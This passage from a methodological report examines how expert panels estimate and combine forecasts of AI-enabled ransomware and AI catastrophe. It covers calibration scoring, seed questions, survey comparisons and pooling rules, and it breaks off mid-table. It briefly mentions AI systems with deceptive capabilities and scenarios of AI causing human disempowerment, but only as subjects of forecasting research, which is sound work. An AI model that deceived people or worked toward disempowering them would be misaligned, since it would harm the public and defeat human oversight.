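Some answers in the ransomware panel suggest that the experts' attention slipped. One expert gave a value only a third as large as the baseline, which would mean that AI makes the attackers much worse off. SaferAI suspects this person overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. That could be carelessness, or the expert may have thought that solving harder puzzles would make no difference to the crime.

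The right experts are also hard to find. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues thought that useful estimates require deep knowledge of both AI and the risk domain, and that very few people have both. Such experts are easier to find in cybersecurity, which already overlaps with AI. Murray and colleagues expect fewer people to know both AI and biology, which is a problem for models of deliberate epidemics. Jackson and colleagues think a practical understanding of AI will become more common with time.

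Superforecasters could fill some of the gap. They are easier to find than people with both kinds of knowledge, and some workshop participants thought they could compete with specialists on certain questions. Others doubted this for highly technical questions, such as how much a given capability helps with one step of a cyberattack. On SaferAI's panel, the superforecasters questioned the experts' reasoning but did not supply the estimates.

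SaferAI gives the experts on its panel equal weight by picking one at random, with the same chance for each, every time its simulation draws a set of values. But experts on a panel like this know different things and are probably not equally good at judging what they don't know.

### Testing the experts with known answers

Giving the most confident experts more weight would be a mistake. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* notes that more confident individuals are no more accurate on average.

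SaferAI also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were farther from the group's average. An expert who disagrees with eight equally informed colleagues should usually be less certain. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. SaferAI does not call this calibration, because the whole group could be far from the truth.

To measure calibration, an analyst needs questions with known answers. Roger Cooke set out a procedure for using them in 1991, which he called the classical model. The analyst asks each expert the study's main questions along with seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the expert does not. The analyst then weights the experts by their results on the seed questions, a method called performance weighting.

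*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) gives the formulas. For each seed, the expert usually states three values that she thinks have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being above the true answer. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. If she is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into the bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

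With 20 seeds, that means 1, 9, 9 and 1. The analyst measures how far the actual counts are from this pattern:

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ),

where N is the number of seeds, sₖ the share of true answers that fell into bin k, and pₖ the share that should have. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. If the counts match the pattern exactly, T is zero.

The calibration score is a p-value: the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by bad luck. The analyst reads it from the chi-squared distribution, which for four bins has three degrees of freedom. Here are two invented experts:

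| | Perfect match | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth below the 5% value | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Above the 95% value | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| T | 0 | 1.78 | 20.4 |
| Calibration score | 1 | 0.62 | 0.00014 |

Expert A's counts are well within the range of ordinary luck, but Expert B's are not, and her score is more than 4,000 times lower. Yet Haran describes her result, with half of the true answers falling outside her 90% ranges, as typical.

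An expert could be well calibrated and still useless if she gave enormous ranges for everything. The classical model therefore includes an information score, which is higher when the expert's distribution is more concentrated. For each seed, the analyst first sets an overall range. It runs from the lowest to the highest of all the experts' values and the true answer, with an extra 10% at each end. The information score for that seed is

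I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ),

where rₖ is the share of the overall range that bin k takes up. The analyst then averages over the seeds.

Suppose the overall range is 0 to 100. Expert A's three values are 20, 50 and 80, which give an information score of 0.23. Expert B's are 40, 50 and 60, which give 1.15. If both experts answer every seed question this way, B scores about five times as high as A for information.

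Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores:

weight ∝ calibration score × information score.

Multiplying each expert's calibration score by their information score gives Expert A a weight of 0.62 × 0.23, or about 0.14, and Expert B a weight of 0.00014 × 1.15, or about 0.00016. Expert A therefore has 99.9% of the total weight. Expert B's narrow ranges earn her a higher information score, but this hardly helps her because calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands, while information scores usually differ much less.

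The analyst usually also sets a cut-off and gives no weight to experts whose calibration scores fall below it. To choose the cut-off, she scores the panel's weighted average on the seed questions as if it were another expert, then picks the cut-off that gives the average the highest score. This often leaves one or two experts with nearly all the weight.

### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

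Calleo tested the weights on simulated panels of eight experts, some of whom were biased or overconfident. The experts answered 20 seed questions and then 40 new ones. Without a cut-off, performance weights reduced the error on the new questions by 13 to 19% compared with equal weights. The recommended cut-off removed most of this benefit by concentrating the weight on one or two experts, with results ranging from 6% better than equal weights to about 1% worse.

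In this simulation, experts who were biased on the seed questions were also biased on the new questions, because Calleo programmed them that way. The result shows that performance weights help if faults carry over from the seed questions to the real ones, but it can't show that they do.

Researchers have argued for years about the evidence from real panels. The real questions in a study often have no known answers, so researchers commonly calculate the weights from some of the seed questions and test them on the others. Calleo points out that if the seed questions have something in common, an expert who happened to be right about it will do well on both sets, and the test will make the weights look better than they are.

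Many experts in real studies fail the calibration test. Calleo reanalysed 45 published studies with 453 experts and found that 75% of the experts had a calibration score below 0.05. Only 5% of perfectly calibrated experts should score that low. The best argument for trying something other than equal weights is that, if most members of a panel are this overconfident, equal weights give most of the weight to people whose ranges are too narrow.

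### Four weaknesses of the score

Most studies use few seed questions, so they can miss overconfident experts whom a longer test would catch. The median in Calleo's collection was ten seeds, and the maximum was 21. Suppose that 40% of the true answers fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, half above and half below. Her calibration score would be 0.10 with ten seeds, which would not look alarming, but 0.006 with 20.

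The weights also depend heavily on which seeds the analyst picks. If two of Expert A's 20 seeds had been different, giving counts of 3, 7, 7 and 3, her calibration score would have dropped from 0.62 to 0.10, and she would have lost five-sixths of her weight relative to anyone whose scores stayed the same. Luck alone can cause differences this large, because a perfectly calibrated expert is about as likely to score 0.1 as 0.9. Using a p-value to reject terrible experts is reasonable, but using it to give one decent expert nine times the weight of another is much harder to defend.

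Critics also object that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, which would give people their best expected score when they say what they believe. An expert who knew almost nothing about the 20 seeds could get a perfect calibration score. She would give absurdly wide ranges on 18 seeds, with a middle value far too high on nine of them and far too low on the other nine. She would then place her whole range far above any sensible answer on one of the last two seeds and far below on the other, which would make the counts 1, 9, 9 and 1. Few experts would bother to do this, so it is probably a smaller problem in practice than the choice of seeds.

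Calleo is concerned that seeds are often related. The p-value is correct only if the seeds are independent, meaning that a surprise on one doesn't change the chance of a surprise on the others. In one study of political violence, eight of the seeds were the numbers of terrorist attacks in eight regions in the same year. A worldwide surge in terrorism would have pushed many of the answers above the experts' ranges at once, and the experts would have looked very badly calibrated for failing to foresee a single development.

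In Calleo's simulations with strongly related seed questions, 25% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05 on a test of 20 seeds. With 100 seeds, 68% did, so asking more questions of the same kind makes low scores more common among these experts. If every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can provide as much information as 15 independent ones.

A simple correction is to replace the number of seeds in the formula with the number of independent seeds that would carry the same information. For a study of oil markets and economic growth, Calleo estimated that 20 seeds carried as much information as about 11 independent ones. Applying the correction to the invented experts raises A's calibration score from 0.62 to 0.81 and B's from 0.00014 to 0.011. The gap shrinks from a factor of more than 4,000 to about 75. B still does badly, but the evidence against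 her is much weaker.

However, the correction did not improve the simulated forecasts, and in some cases it made them slightly worse. The original scores penalize every expert too much, but they penalize poorly calibrated experts the most, so the weights can still work well. Calleo recommends the correction mainly for interpreting the scores. The size of the correction also depends on assumptions about how the seeds are related. Under other assumptions, the 20 oil seeds were equivalent to between 8 and 14 independent seeds.

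### Seeds for AI harm

No published frontier AI risk model appears to have used performance weights. The closest application is probably *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), in which the "experts" are language models answering benchmark questions. Cooke's method gave most of the weight to the strongest models, and it performed better than equal weights or a majority vote when the panel included confidently wrong members. But the study's seed questions were the same kind as its real questions, an advantage AI risk modellers don't have.

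The natural source of seed questions is the experts' own field. *Expert Status and Performance*, an earlier study of how well experts judge, gave each group five to ten factual questions from its own area. For a ransomware panel, an analyst might ask about attack rates, ransom sizes or how long intruders spend in a network before anyone notices. These questions would test the experts' knowledge of ordinary cybercrime but would be a poor test of how well they judge the effect of AI.

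Trials that compare people working with and without AI would be closer to the real questions, but there are few of them. SaferAI hopes to register predictions before such trials in cybersecurity, and Murray and colleagues think the results may be the least noisy check available. An analyst could also base seed questions on the results if the experts answered before publication.

Threat intelligence, the data that security firms collect about attacks, is more plentiful. One of SaferAI's risk models predicts a large rise in double-extortion ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and threaten to publish them, once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues think the rise would be big enough for security firms to notice. They also warn that AI capabilities and attack rates are changing together, which makes it hard to tell which AI model caused which change in attacks.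 That matters less for a seed question, since the expert only has to predict the number, not explain it.

To score an expert's calibration, the analyst has to know the right answers, and in cybersecurity there may not be agreed ones. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues noted that estimates of damage vary widely between sources. If one firm puts average losses at $100,000 and another at $300,000, an expert's range might contain one figure but not the other. The expert's weight would then depend on which firm the analyst trusts.

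Benchmark results are at least unambiguous. An analyst could ask how many Cybench puzzles an unreleased model will solve, and have the answer within months. But all the seeds about AI would depend on how fast AI is improving. A panel surprised by one powerful new model could err in the same direction on the benchmark score, the trial result and the rise in attacks. Calleo warns about related seeds like these, and 20 of them might be only as informative as a handful of independent ones.

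The extra work would be manageable, since SaferAI's experts already make 50 estimates twice and answering 20 seed questions once would add only a fifth to that. The results could be useful even if SaferAI kept its equal weights. If the true answers fell outside the panel's 80% ranges half the time, the analysts would know to widen everyone's ranges before running the simulation. Measuring how overconfident the panel is as a whole takes far less evidence than ranking its members.

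### From seeds to catastrophes

Some skill would plausibly carry over from seed questions to the real ones. Someone who gives narrow ranges for last year's ransom payments will probably do the same for next year's. Knowledge carries over less well. In the study of language models, the weights changed from one academic subject to another, which suggests that a panel member can deserve trust in one field but not in another. Jackson and colleagues leave open whether superforecasters' skill would extend to technical questions about AI, and the same doubt applies to a security expert who does well on seed questions.

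Rare events pose a further difficulty that better seeds would not solve. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of some catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. To find out who judges such risks better, an analyst might ask both about 20 other equally rare events. Most likely none of the 20 would happen, whichever expert was right. Even if the true chance were 1% each time, the analyst would need about 300 independent questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event.

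Breaking a scenario into steps can produce probabilities large enough to test with 20 seed questions. A single step might succeed 25% or 50% of the time, even if the whole chain succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts. An analyst could then learn something about how well the experts judge phishing or malware without waiting for a disaster. The seed questions wouldn't test whether the modeller had chosen the right steps, or whether the experts had correctly imagined a kind of attack that nobody has tried.

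Weights also cannot correct a mistake that the whole panel makes. In the political violence study, all 15 experts who answered every seed question had calibration scores below 0.001. The classical model still gave one of these experts 98% of the total weight.

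## How far apart are the experts' figures?

Weighting the experts matters only if they disagree. On SaferAI's ransomware panel, the nine experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, varied far more than their estimates of the probability that a step would succeed. The quantity estimates also varied more as the benchmark task got harder, while the spread of the probability estimates stayed much the same.

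*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges that part of this may be simple arithmetic, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Once inside a small company's network, gangs of this kind gain administrator rights about 70% of the time without AI. An expert who thinks AI would change nothing and one who thinks it would make success certain would therefore give figures that differ by a factor of only 1.4. The number of gangs has no such ceiling. Starting from a baseline of 200, one expert might say 220 and another 2,000, and their estimates of total risk would differ by the same factor of nine. The panel's combined distribution for total risk was so lopsided that its mean lay above the 75th percentile.

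### What the nine experts argued about

Many of the disputes in the panel's workshop were about how criminals work rather than what AI can do. These gangs rent their ransomware from larger operations, and some experts thought the hard part was being accepted by one. LockBit, one of the larger operations, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin, which a language model doesn't help them get. Others expected new gangs to use old, openly available ransomware code. Some objected that a gang also needs a name that victims recognise as a credible threat.

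The experts also disagreed about whom AI would help. If it helped only the weaker gangs, the average success rate would still rise. But the weaker gangs may carry out few of the attacks. One argument for this was that the top eight sellers of access to hacked networks account for 80% of all listings, and ransomware attacks are probably just as concentrated among a few gangs.

Experts disagreed about the probability of getting the victim to pay more than about most other steps. Several found it hard to judge how well a model would negotiate a ransom from its success at hacking puzzles. In older models, coding and persuasion tended to improve together, but newer training methods can produce a model that is excellent at technical work but not much better at writing.

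The experts also differed in how much they widened their ranges when their guesses were unusual. SaferAI's measure of this, mentioned earlier, is a rank correlation, which is 1 if an expert's widest ranges always go with her most unusual guesses and 0 if there is no relationship. The expert who scored 0.8 usually gave wider ranges when her guesses were further from the others', while the one who scored 0.08 was about as confident whether or not the others agreed with her.

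A low score isn't always a fault, because an expert who knows something the others don't should give an unusual estimate and be confident in it. Some of the spread may also come from mistakes, such as the estimate below the baseline or the answer that never changed with difficulty. One person's misreading can affect about 11% of the draws in SaferAI's simulation, because that is the share each expert supplies.

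### Two groups that never heard each other

The Cybench workshop shows what discussion can do to a disagreement, because the organisers split the experts into two groups and each group talked only among itself. Five experts stayed to the end and understood the question. These are their estimates of the chance that the criminals succeed with the malware step, before and after discussion:

| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | Group A before | Group A after | Group B before | Group B after |
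|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four hours for the fastest human team | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |
| Five and a half hours | 65%, 70%, 75% | 70%, 70%, 75% | 37%, 38% | 38%, 38% |

On the four-hour puzzle, discussion narrowed the range of estimates in Group A from 20 percentage points to 5, and in Group B from 3 to 0. But the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25.

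Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that can solve such hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought that solving isolated puzzles differs from real malware work, which is messy and involves many problems at once. It added that few people know how to use a model effectively for such work. By the last puzzle, one of them wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from the task's difficulty to whether it resembled a real network.

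Five people are too few to prove much, and Murray and colleagues don't treat the difference as statistically significant. But they would have reported about 72% for the hardest puzzle if they had run only Group A, and 38% if they had run only Group B, with very little visible disagreement in either case.

### 272 experts and 24 risks

The Delphi study introduced earlier, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is much larger. The team recruited 272 experts in 37 countries through its own database, referrals, professional networks and a public sign-up form. Each expert needed two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The team surveyed them online in September, October and November 2025, and between rounds showed them charts of the panel's answers and anonymous reasons for those answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

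Each expert answered only for the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of answers ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. These are three of the ten kinds of harm on the scale:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
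| Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The experts did this twice. The first scenario, business as usual, assumed that governments and organisations would add no new measures against AI risks. The second assumed unspecified "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

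Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic efforts, both fell to about 12%, five risks remained above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%, including exposure to toxic content.

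The individual answers behind these averages vary widely. The study gives a 95% confidence interval of 15.1 to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks, but this measures uncertainty about the average, not the range of opinion. Dividing half the interval's width by 1.96 and multiplying by the square root of the number of experts, 84, gives a rough standard deviation of 29 percentage points for the individual answers. A panel in which three-quarters of the members said 5% and the rest said 69% would have about the same average and spread. The study also notes that the experts' average severity scores were close together, while their probabilities of catastrophe differed sharply.

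### A gap of 70 times

The Forecasting Research Institute, a research group that studies forecasting methods, runs a rival panel called LEAP, short for Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In its ninth survey, in May and June 2026, LEAP's experts gave a 0.3% probability that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2030, rising to 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The Delphi panel's highest figure for roughly the same period is about 70 times the 2030 estimate. However, the two panels were answering very different questions:

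| | Delphi study | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion or more in losses, or an equivalent such as global democratic collapse | Over 10% of the world's people die within five years |
| Cause | One type of AI risk at a time | AI in general |
| Assumption | No new measures against AI risks | None |
| Answer | 100 points divided among five levels | A probability |
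| Summary | Mean | Median |

The definition of catastrophe probably affects the experts' figures most. LEAP's threshold is the death of 10 per cent of the world's people, which is more than 800 million. That is about 800 times as high as a threshold of one million deaths, and no financial loss can meet it.

LEAP's estimates depend heavily on how severe the event must be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts also gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031, 50 times the same panel's figure for the larger catastrophe. The smaller event doesn't match the Delphi definition either. Its death threshold is far lower, but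 it must be a single event and it excludes intangible harm.

The Delphi scale's financial threshold of $100 billion is also easier to reach than the word "catastrophic" suggests. Reported US losses from cyber-enabled crime were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and LEAP's median forecasts imply a total of about $170 billion from 2026 to 2030 even if AI progresses slowly. AI would be responsible for only part of that, but an expert who adds up five years of AI-enabled fraud worldwide could reach the threshold without imagining any single disaster.

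Intangible harm is harder to compare. The Delphi team concedes that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million, yet both count as catastrophic on its scale. Two experts who expect the same future could still give different answers if one was thinking about deaths and the other about democracy.

Using a mean instead of a median may raise the Delphi figure several times. In the invented panel above, the mean is 21% and the median is 5%. The assumption of no new measures matters less, since relaxing it lowered the figure for weapons and cyberattacks by less than half.

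Asking experts to divide points among five boxes may also have raised the figures. An expert with no firm view who divides the points evenly gives catastrophe 20%, and one who wants to allow for a small chance of it may well give it 5 points. Someone asked directly for a probability might write 0.1%. Nobody tested this effect in the study, but it would help explain why the figure stayed above 5% even for toxic content.

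LEAP's 0.3% covers every way in which AI could cause a catastrophe, while each Delphi figure covers a single type of risk. This difference should make LEAP's figure higher, not lower, because the chance of at least one catastrophe must be at least as high as the chance of the likeliest one. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85%. The Delphi team warns against this calculation because it did not ask for a combined probability and the risks are probably correlated.

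Differences in recruitment are the hardest to measure. The Delphi team acknowledges that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, especially about their own specialty. In an extreme case, 59 attendees of a 2026 summit on existential security gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. LEAP's experts gave 5% for an AI-related catastrophe over the same period, though the definitions again differ.

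The differences in definition, summary method and assumptions could together account for more than the whole gap, so the comparison doesn't show that the panels disagree at all, let alone by a factor of 70. Testing whether they disagree would require asking both panels the same question.

### The 2022 tournament

Experts disagree even when they answer the same question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between experts made up about half of the total variation in forecasts across all of LEAP's questions. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

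The best-known attempt to argue such differences away was the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together specialists in nuclear, biological and AI risks with superforecasters and asked for the chance of catastrophe and human extinction from any cause by 2100. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the medians:

| | Catastrophe | Extinction |
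|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

The two groups did not converge, even though participants had incentives to persuade one another and exchanged millions of words over several months. The middle 90% of individual forecasts for extinction from AI ran from about one in a million to 37%, even after excluding the seven people who answered zero.

Recruitment may be part of the explanation here too. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement work on existential risk. In 2026, LEAP's AI experts gave a median of 10% by 2100 on a version of the same question about catastrophe from any cause. That is half the 2022 experts' figure and close to the 2022 superforecasters'. The change could reflect the choice of experts or developments over those four years.

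Superforecasters sometimes give higher probabilities than experts. For the smaller event in LEAP's survey, with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the superforecasters' median was 70% and the experts' was 62%.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a 2023 follow-up, describes how 11 concerned experts and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, looked for the source of their disagreement about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Differing definitions explained only some of this gap. When the organisers asked for the chance that more than 60% of people would die within a five-year period, the median was 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics.

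The participants searched for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. A crux can narrow the gap only if the two groups expect different answers or draw different conclusions from the same answer. One of the best cruxes was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1 percentage point out of 20. Neither group changed its forecasts much during the study. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were closer, however. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity in that time and the concerned group gave 40%, so much of their disagreement seems to be about timing.

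Breaking a forecast into steps can show where a disagreement lies. In 2023, superforecasters reviewed a six-step argument that AI would cause an existential catastrophe. The first three steps were about whether people could and would build the dangerous systems and how hard it would be to make them safe. The superforecasters' figures for these steps multiply to 42%, twice the author's 21%. The last three steps led from serious failures to human disempowerment and catastrophe, and here the superforecasters' figures multiply to 0.5% and the author's to 25%. The disagreement was mainly about these later steps, so more debate about when advanced AI will arrive would not have resolved it.

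### Which disagreements another round can reduce

Another round is most useful when people have understood the question differently. For the easiest puzzle in the Cybench workshop, one expert began at 75% while the other two in the group said about 25%. After five minutes of discussion, the first expert came down to 30%. Other ambiguities remained, and the experts asked how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. Murray and colleagues noticed that the experts were making slightly different assumptions.

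Problems with the questions are easier to fix before the first round. The Delphi team tested its severity scale on six experts, who thought aloud as they used it, and raised the threshold for a catastrophic loss from $10 billion to $100 billion. This left a gap in the scale, so an expert who expected a $50 billion loss had no correct box to choose. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes a panel member who called the question "severely flawed" because substantial harm had already happened. This person would count a year of unemployment for 200 graphic designers as substantial harm, even if society as a whole benefited. Others may have counted only net harm, a difference in interpretation that evidence about AI would not resolve.

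Discussion can help with some disagreements about facts but not others. If one expert knows how concentrated the market for hacked networks is, she can tell the others, and their estimates may move closer together for a good reason. But nobody at the Cybench workshop knew how well puzzle-solving predicts success with real malware. They could learn this from a trial comparing attackers with and without AI, but not from talking longer.

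The pace of AI progress is another unknown of this kind. LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Two people who accept both figures could still give overall estimates that differ by a factor of 12 because they expect different rates of progress. Asking for an estimate under each condition, as LEAP did, separates disagreement about the pace of progress from other disagreements about risk.

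Disagreements about the structure of a scenario require a change to the risk model. Some LEAP forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before deaths could reach 10% of the population. Some experts on SaferAI's panel thought that attackers could move through a network by exploiting flaws or by deceiving staff, and that even a modest AI model would help with the deception. An expert who has to give one number for both routes must average them privately, and a second round only produces another private average. The organisers could instead ask about each route separately and combine the answers in the risk model.

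Some disagreements are about values. The Delphi team found that its experts differed over who should be responsible for AI risks largely because they had different views on liability, which better data would not change. The question of how many deaths are as bad as the loss of democracy also depends on values. A panel can report its members' answers, but pressing them to agree would only hide their differences over what they want.

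## How much does the pooling rule change the aggregate?

Some disagreements remain after every round of discussion, but a risk model needs a single figure or distribution. A pooling rule is the formula that combines several experts' probabilities into one. Almost any sensible rule gives about 35% if the experts say 30%, 35% and 40%. But the choice of rule can change the result severalfold when their estimates differ by a factor of ten or more, as they do for AI catastrophe.

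The table shows the aggregate under six pooling rules for an invented panel of five experts, who put the chance of some catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 5% and 25%. The experts' probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, and o₁ to oₙ are the corresponding odds, where o = p/(1 − p). For example, a probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, or 0.333.

| Rule | Formula | All five | Without the 25% | Lowest expert says zero |
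|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (linear pool) | (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n | 6.28% | 1.6% | 6.26% |
| Trimmed mean | Mean after dropping the highest and lowest | 2.1% | 0.65% | 2.1% |
| Median | Middle answer, or halfway between the middle two | 1% | 0.65% | 1% |
| Geometric mean | (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) | 1.30% | 0.62% | 0 |
| Geometric mean of odds (logarithmic pool) | o = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), then p = o/(1 + o) | 1.38% | 0.63% | 0 |
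| Extremised logarithmic pool | The same, but with o raised to a power a, here 1.5 | 0.17% | 0.05% | 0 |

Extremising moves a pooled probability further from 50%, and the power a sets how far. All six rules weight the experts equally, though an analyst could add performance weights to most of them.

The mean of the five answers is 38 times the extremised figure calculated from the same answers. The expert who said 25% accounts for four-fifths of the mean. Removing her answer lowers the mean by three-quarters, the median by about a third and the logarithmic pool by about half. The mean of five answers cannot be less than a fifth of the highest one, however low the other four are.

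The plain geometric mean can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%, a flaw that the geometric mean of odds corrects. Here the plain version gives 1.30% for the catastrophe and 93.2% for no catastrophe, a total of only 94.5%. Dividing each figure by that total raises the chance of catastrophe to 1.38%, exactly what the geometric mean of odds gives.

Both geometric rules fail if any expert answers zero, because one zero makes the whole product zero. Seven people in the 2022 tournament gave a zero chance of extinction from AI, and any one of them would have been enough to cause this. Very small answers are nearly as much of a problem. If the lowest expert said one in a million instead of 0.1%, the logarithmic pool would drop from 1.38% to 0.35%, and if she said one in a billion, it would drop to 0.09%. No expert has evidence that could distinguish one in a million from one in a billion.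 If an analyst replaces zeros with a small number, the choice of that number therefore determines much of the result.

### What each rule assumes about the evidence

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out when each formula is exactly right. Averaging is right when one of several accounts applies and nobody knows which. Suppose one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and each is right in half of cases. In 2,000 cases, the event would happen about 10 times in the 1,000 where the first expert is right and 100 times in the 1,000 where the second is. That is 5.5% overall, the average of the two answers. The logarithmic pool would give 3.2%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers the same two answers from the position of someone who knows nothing about the subject and can't tell which expert to trust.

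Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, are more critical of the mean. They think it can be justified as a fair representation of a group's opinions, but not as the best reading of the evidence. They recommend the logarithmic pool for experts who all have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it. Their criticism of the mean seems not to apply when experts hold rival accounts of how the world works, which matters for AI because experts often disagree in this way.

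Neither kind of averaging suits experts who each know something the others don't. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, discuss a doctor who is 97% confident about the dose of a drug and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. The colleague's answer should plausibly make the doctor more confident, but any average of the two would make her less so. If the two opinions rest on separate evidence, the right procedure is to multiply the odds:

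o = o₁ × … × oₙ × ((1 − π)/π)^(n−1),

where π is the probability that everyone started from before looking at their own evidence. The last factor stops the analyst from counting that starting point n times.

The result depends heavily on π. If the five invented experts had all started from 1%, the formula would give 4.9%. Starting from 5% would give 0.007%, and starting from 0.1% would give 99.8%. The last figure follows from the assumptions, though it looks absurd, because four of the experts would have found independent reasons to raise their estimate, one of them by a factor of 250. Nobody knows what probability the members of a panel on AI catastrophe started from, or whether they all started from the same one, so multiplying the odds is hard to defend here.

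A Delphi-style panel lies somewhere between the two cases. The experts have read the same material and one another's reasons, but a written rationale can't convey everything someone has learned from a career in incident response. Extremising is a rough allowance for evidence that the experts only partly share. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo et al., 2026) reviews earlier work that justifies it this way. By the same reasoning, a panel's answers need less extremising if its members have discussed the question more thoroughly.

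### Which rule has forecast best?

On ordinary questions, pooling helps but the choice of rule hardly matters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, combined ten forecasts of each event. A single forecast chosen at random had an error score of 0.1182, compared with 0.1140 for the mean, 0.1142 for the trimmed mean and 0.1138 for the median. Pooling reduced the error by about ten times the largest difference between the rules.

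Part of that benefit is guaranteed. The Brier score, a common measure of error, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) shows that the Brier score of the mean of several forecasts is never worse than the average of their individual Brier scores. The same proof doesn't work for the logarithmic pool, but that doesn't make the logarithmic pool less accurate in practice.

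Other studies have found clearer differences in performance between pooling rules. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), the median generally beat the mean on sets of thirty tournament forecasts, as one would expect if a few forecasts were far from the rest. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* compared 21 methods on three sets of expert judgements, and an extremised mean outperformed most of the others on all three. *Aggregating forecasts* describes a test by Satopää and colleagues in which an extremised logarithmic pool had better Brier scores than the mean, the median and several more elaborate formulas, even though the real forecasts did not fit its statistical assumptions. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, one team in the geopolitical forecasting tournaments started with means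 and medians and moved to weighted and extremised formulas.

These successes depend on having many questions with known answers. Satopää and colleagues fitted the strength of the extremising to their data. Peng and colleagues learned the weights for pairs of language models from past questions, and in 11 of 16 groups they found a weighted average of two weaker models that matched or beat the strongest one. An analyst of AI catastrophes has no such record for estimating the weights or the strength of the extremising.

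Extremising also helps only when the experts are usually on the right side of 50%, as *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* points out. Everyone on the invented panel is below 50%, so extremising pushes the figure towards zero. This will look like an improvement in each year without a catastrophe. Even if the true chance is 5% a year, the extremised 0.17% will probably score better than the mean for over a decade, then score very badly when a catastrophe happens.

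Counting correct yes-or-no predictions would not show which rule is more accurate. Tammet and colleagues give the example of two reports of 30% and 80%. The mean is 55%, the logarithmic pool 57% and the multiplied odds 63%. All three are above 50%, so they count as the same prediction, that the event will happen. On the invented panel, the results of all six rules count as predictions that it won't. To learn whether 1.4% or 6.3% is closer to the truth, an analyst would need a large number of resolved questions about equally rare events, which is also the difficulty with seed questions.

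### When to pool in a chain of steps

A step-by-step scenario adds the problem of when to pool. An analyst can average the experts' answers at each step and multiply the averages. Or she can multiply each expert's own answers and then average the products. Two invented panels, each with two experts and an attack of two steps, show how far apart the results can be:

| | Expert A | Expert B | Mean of the products | Product of the means |
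|---|---|---|---|---|
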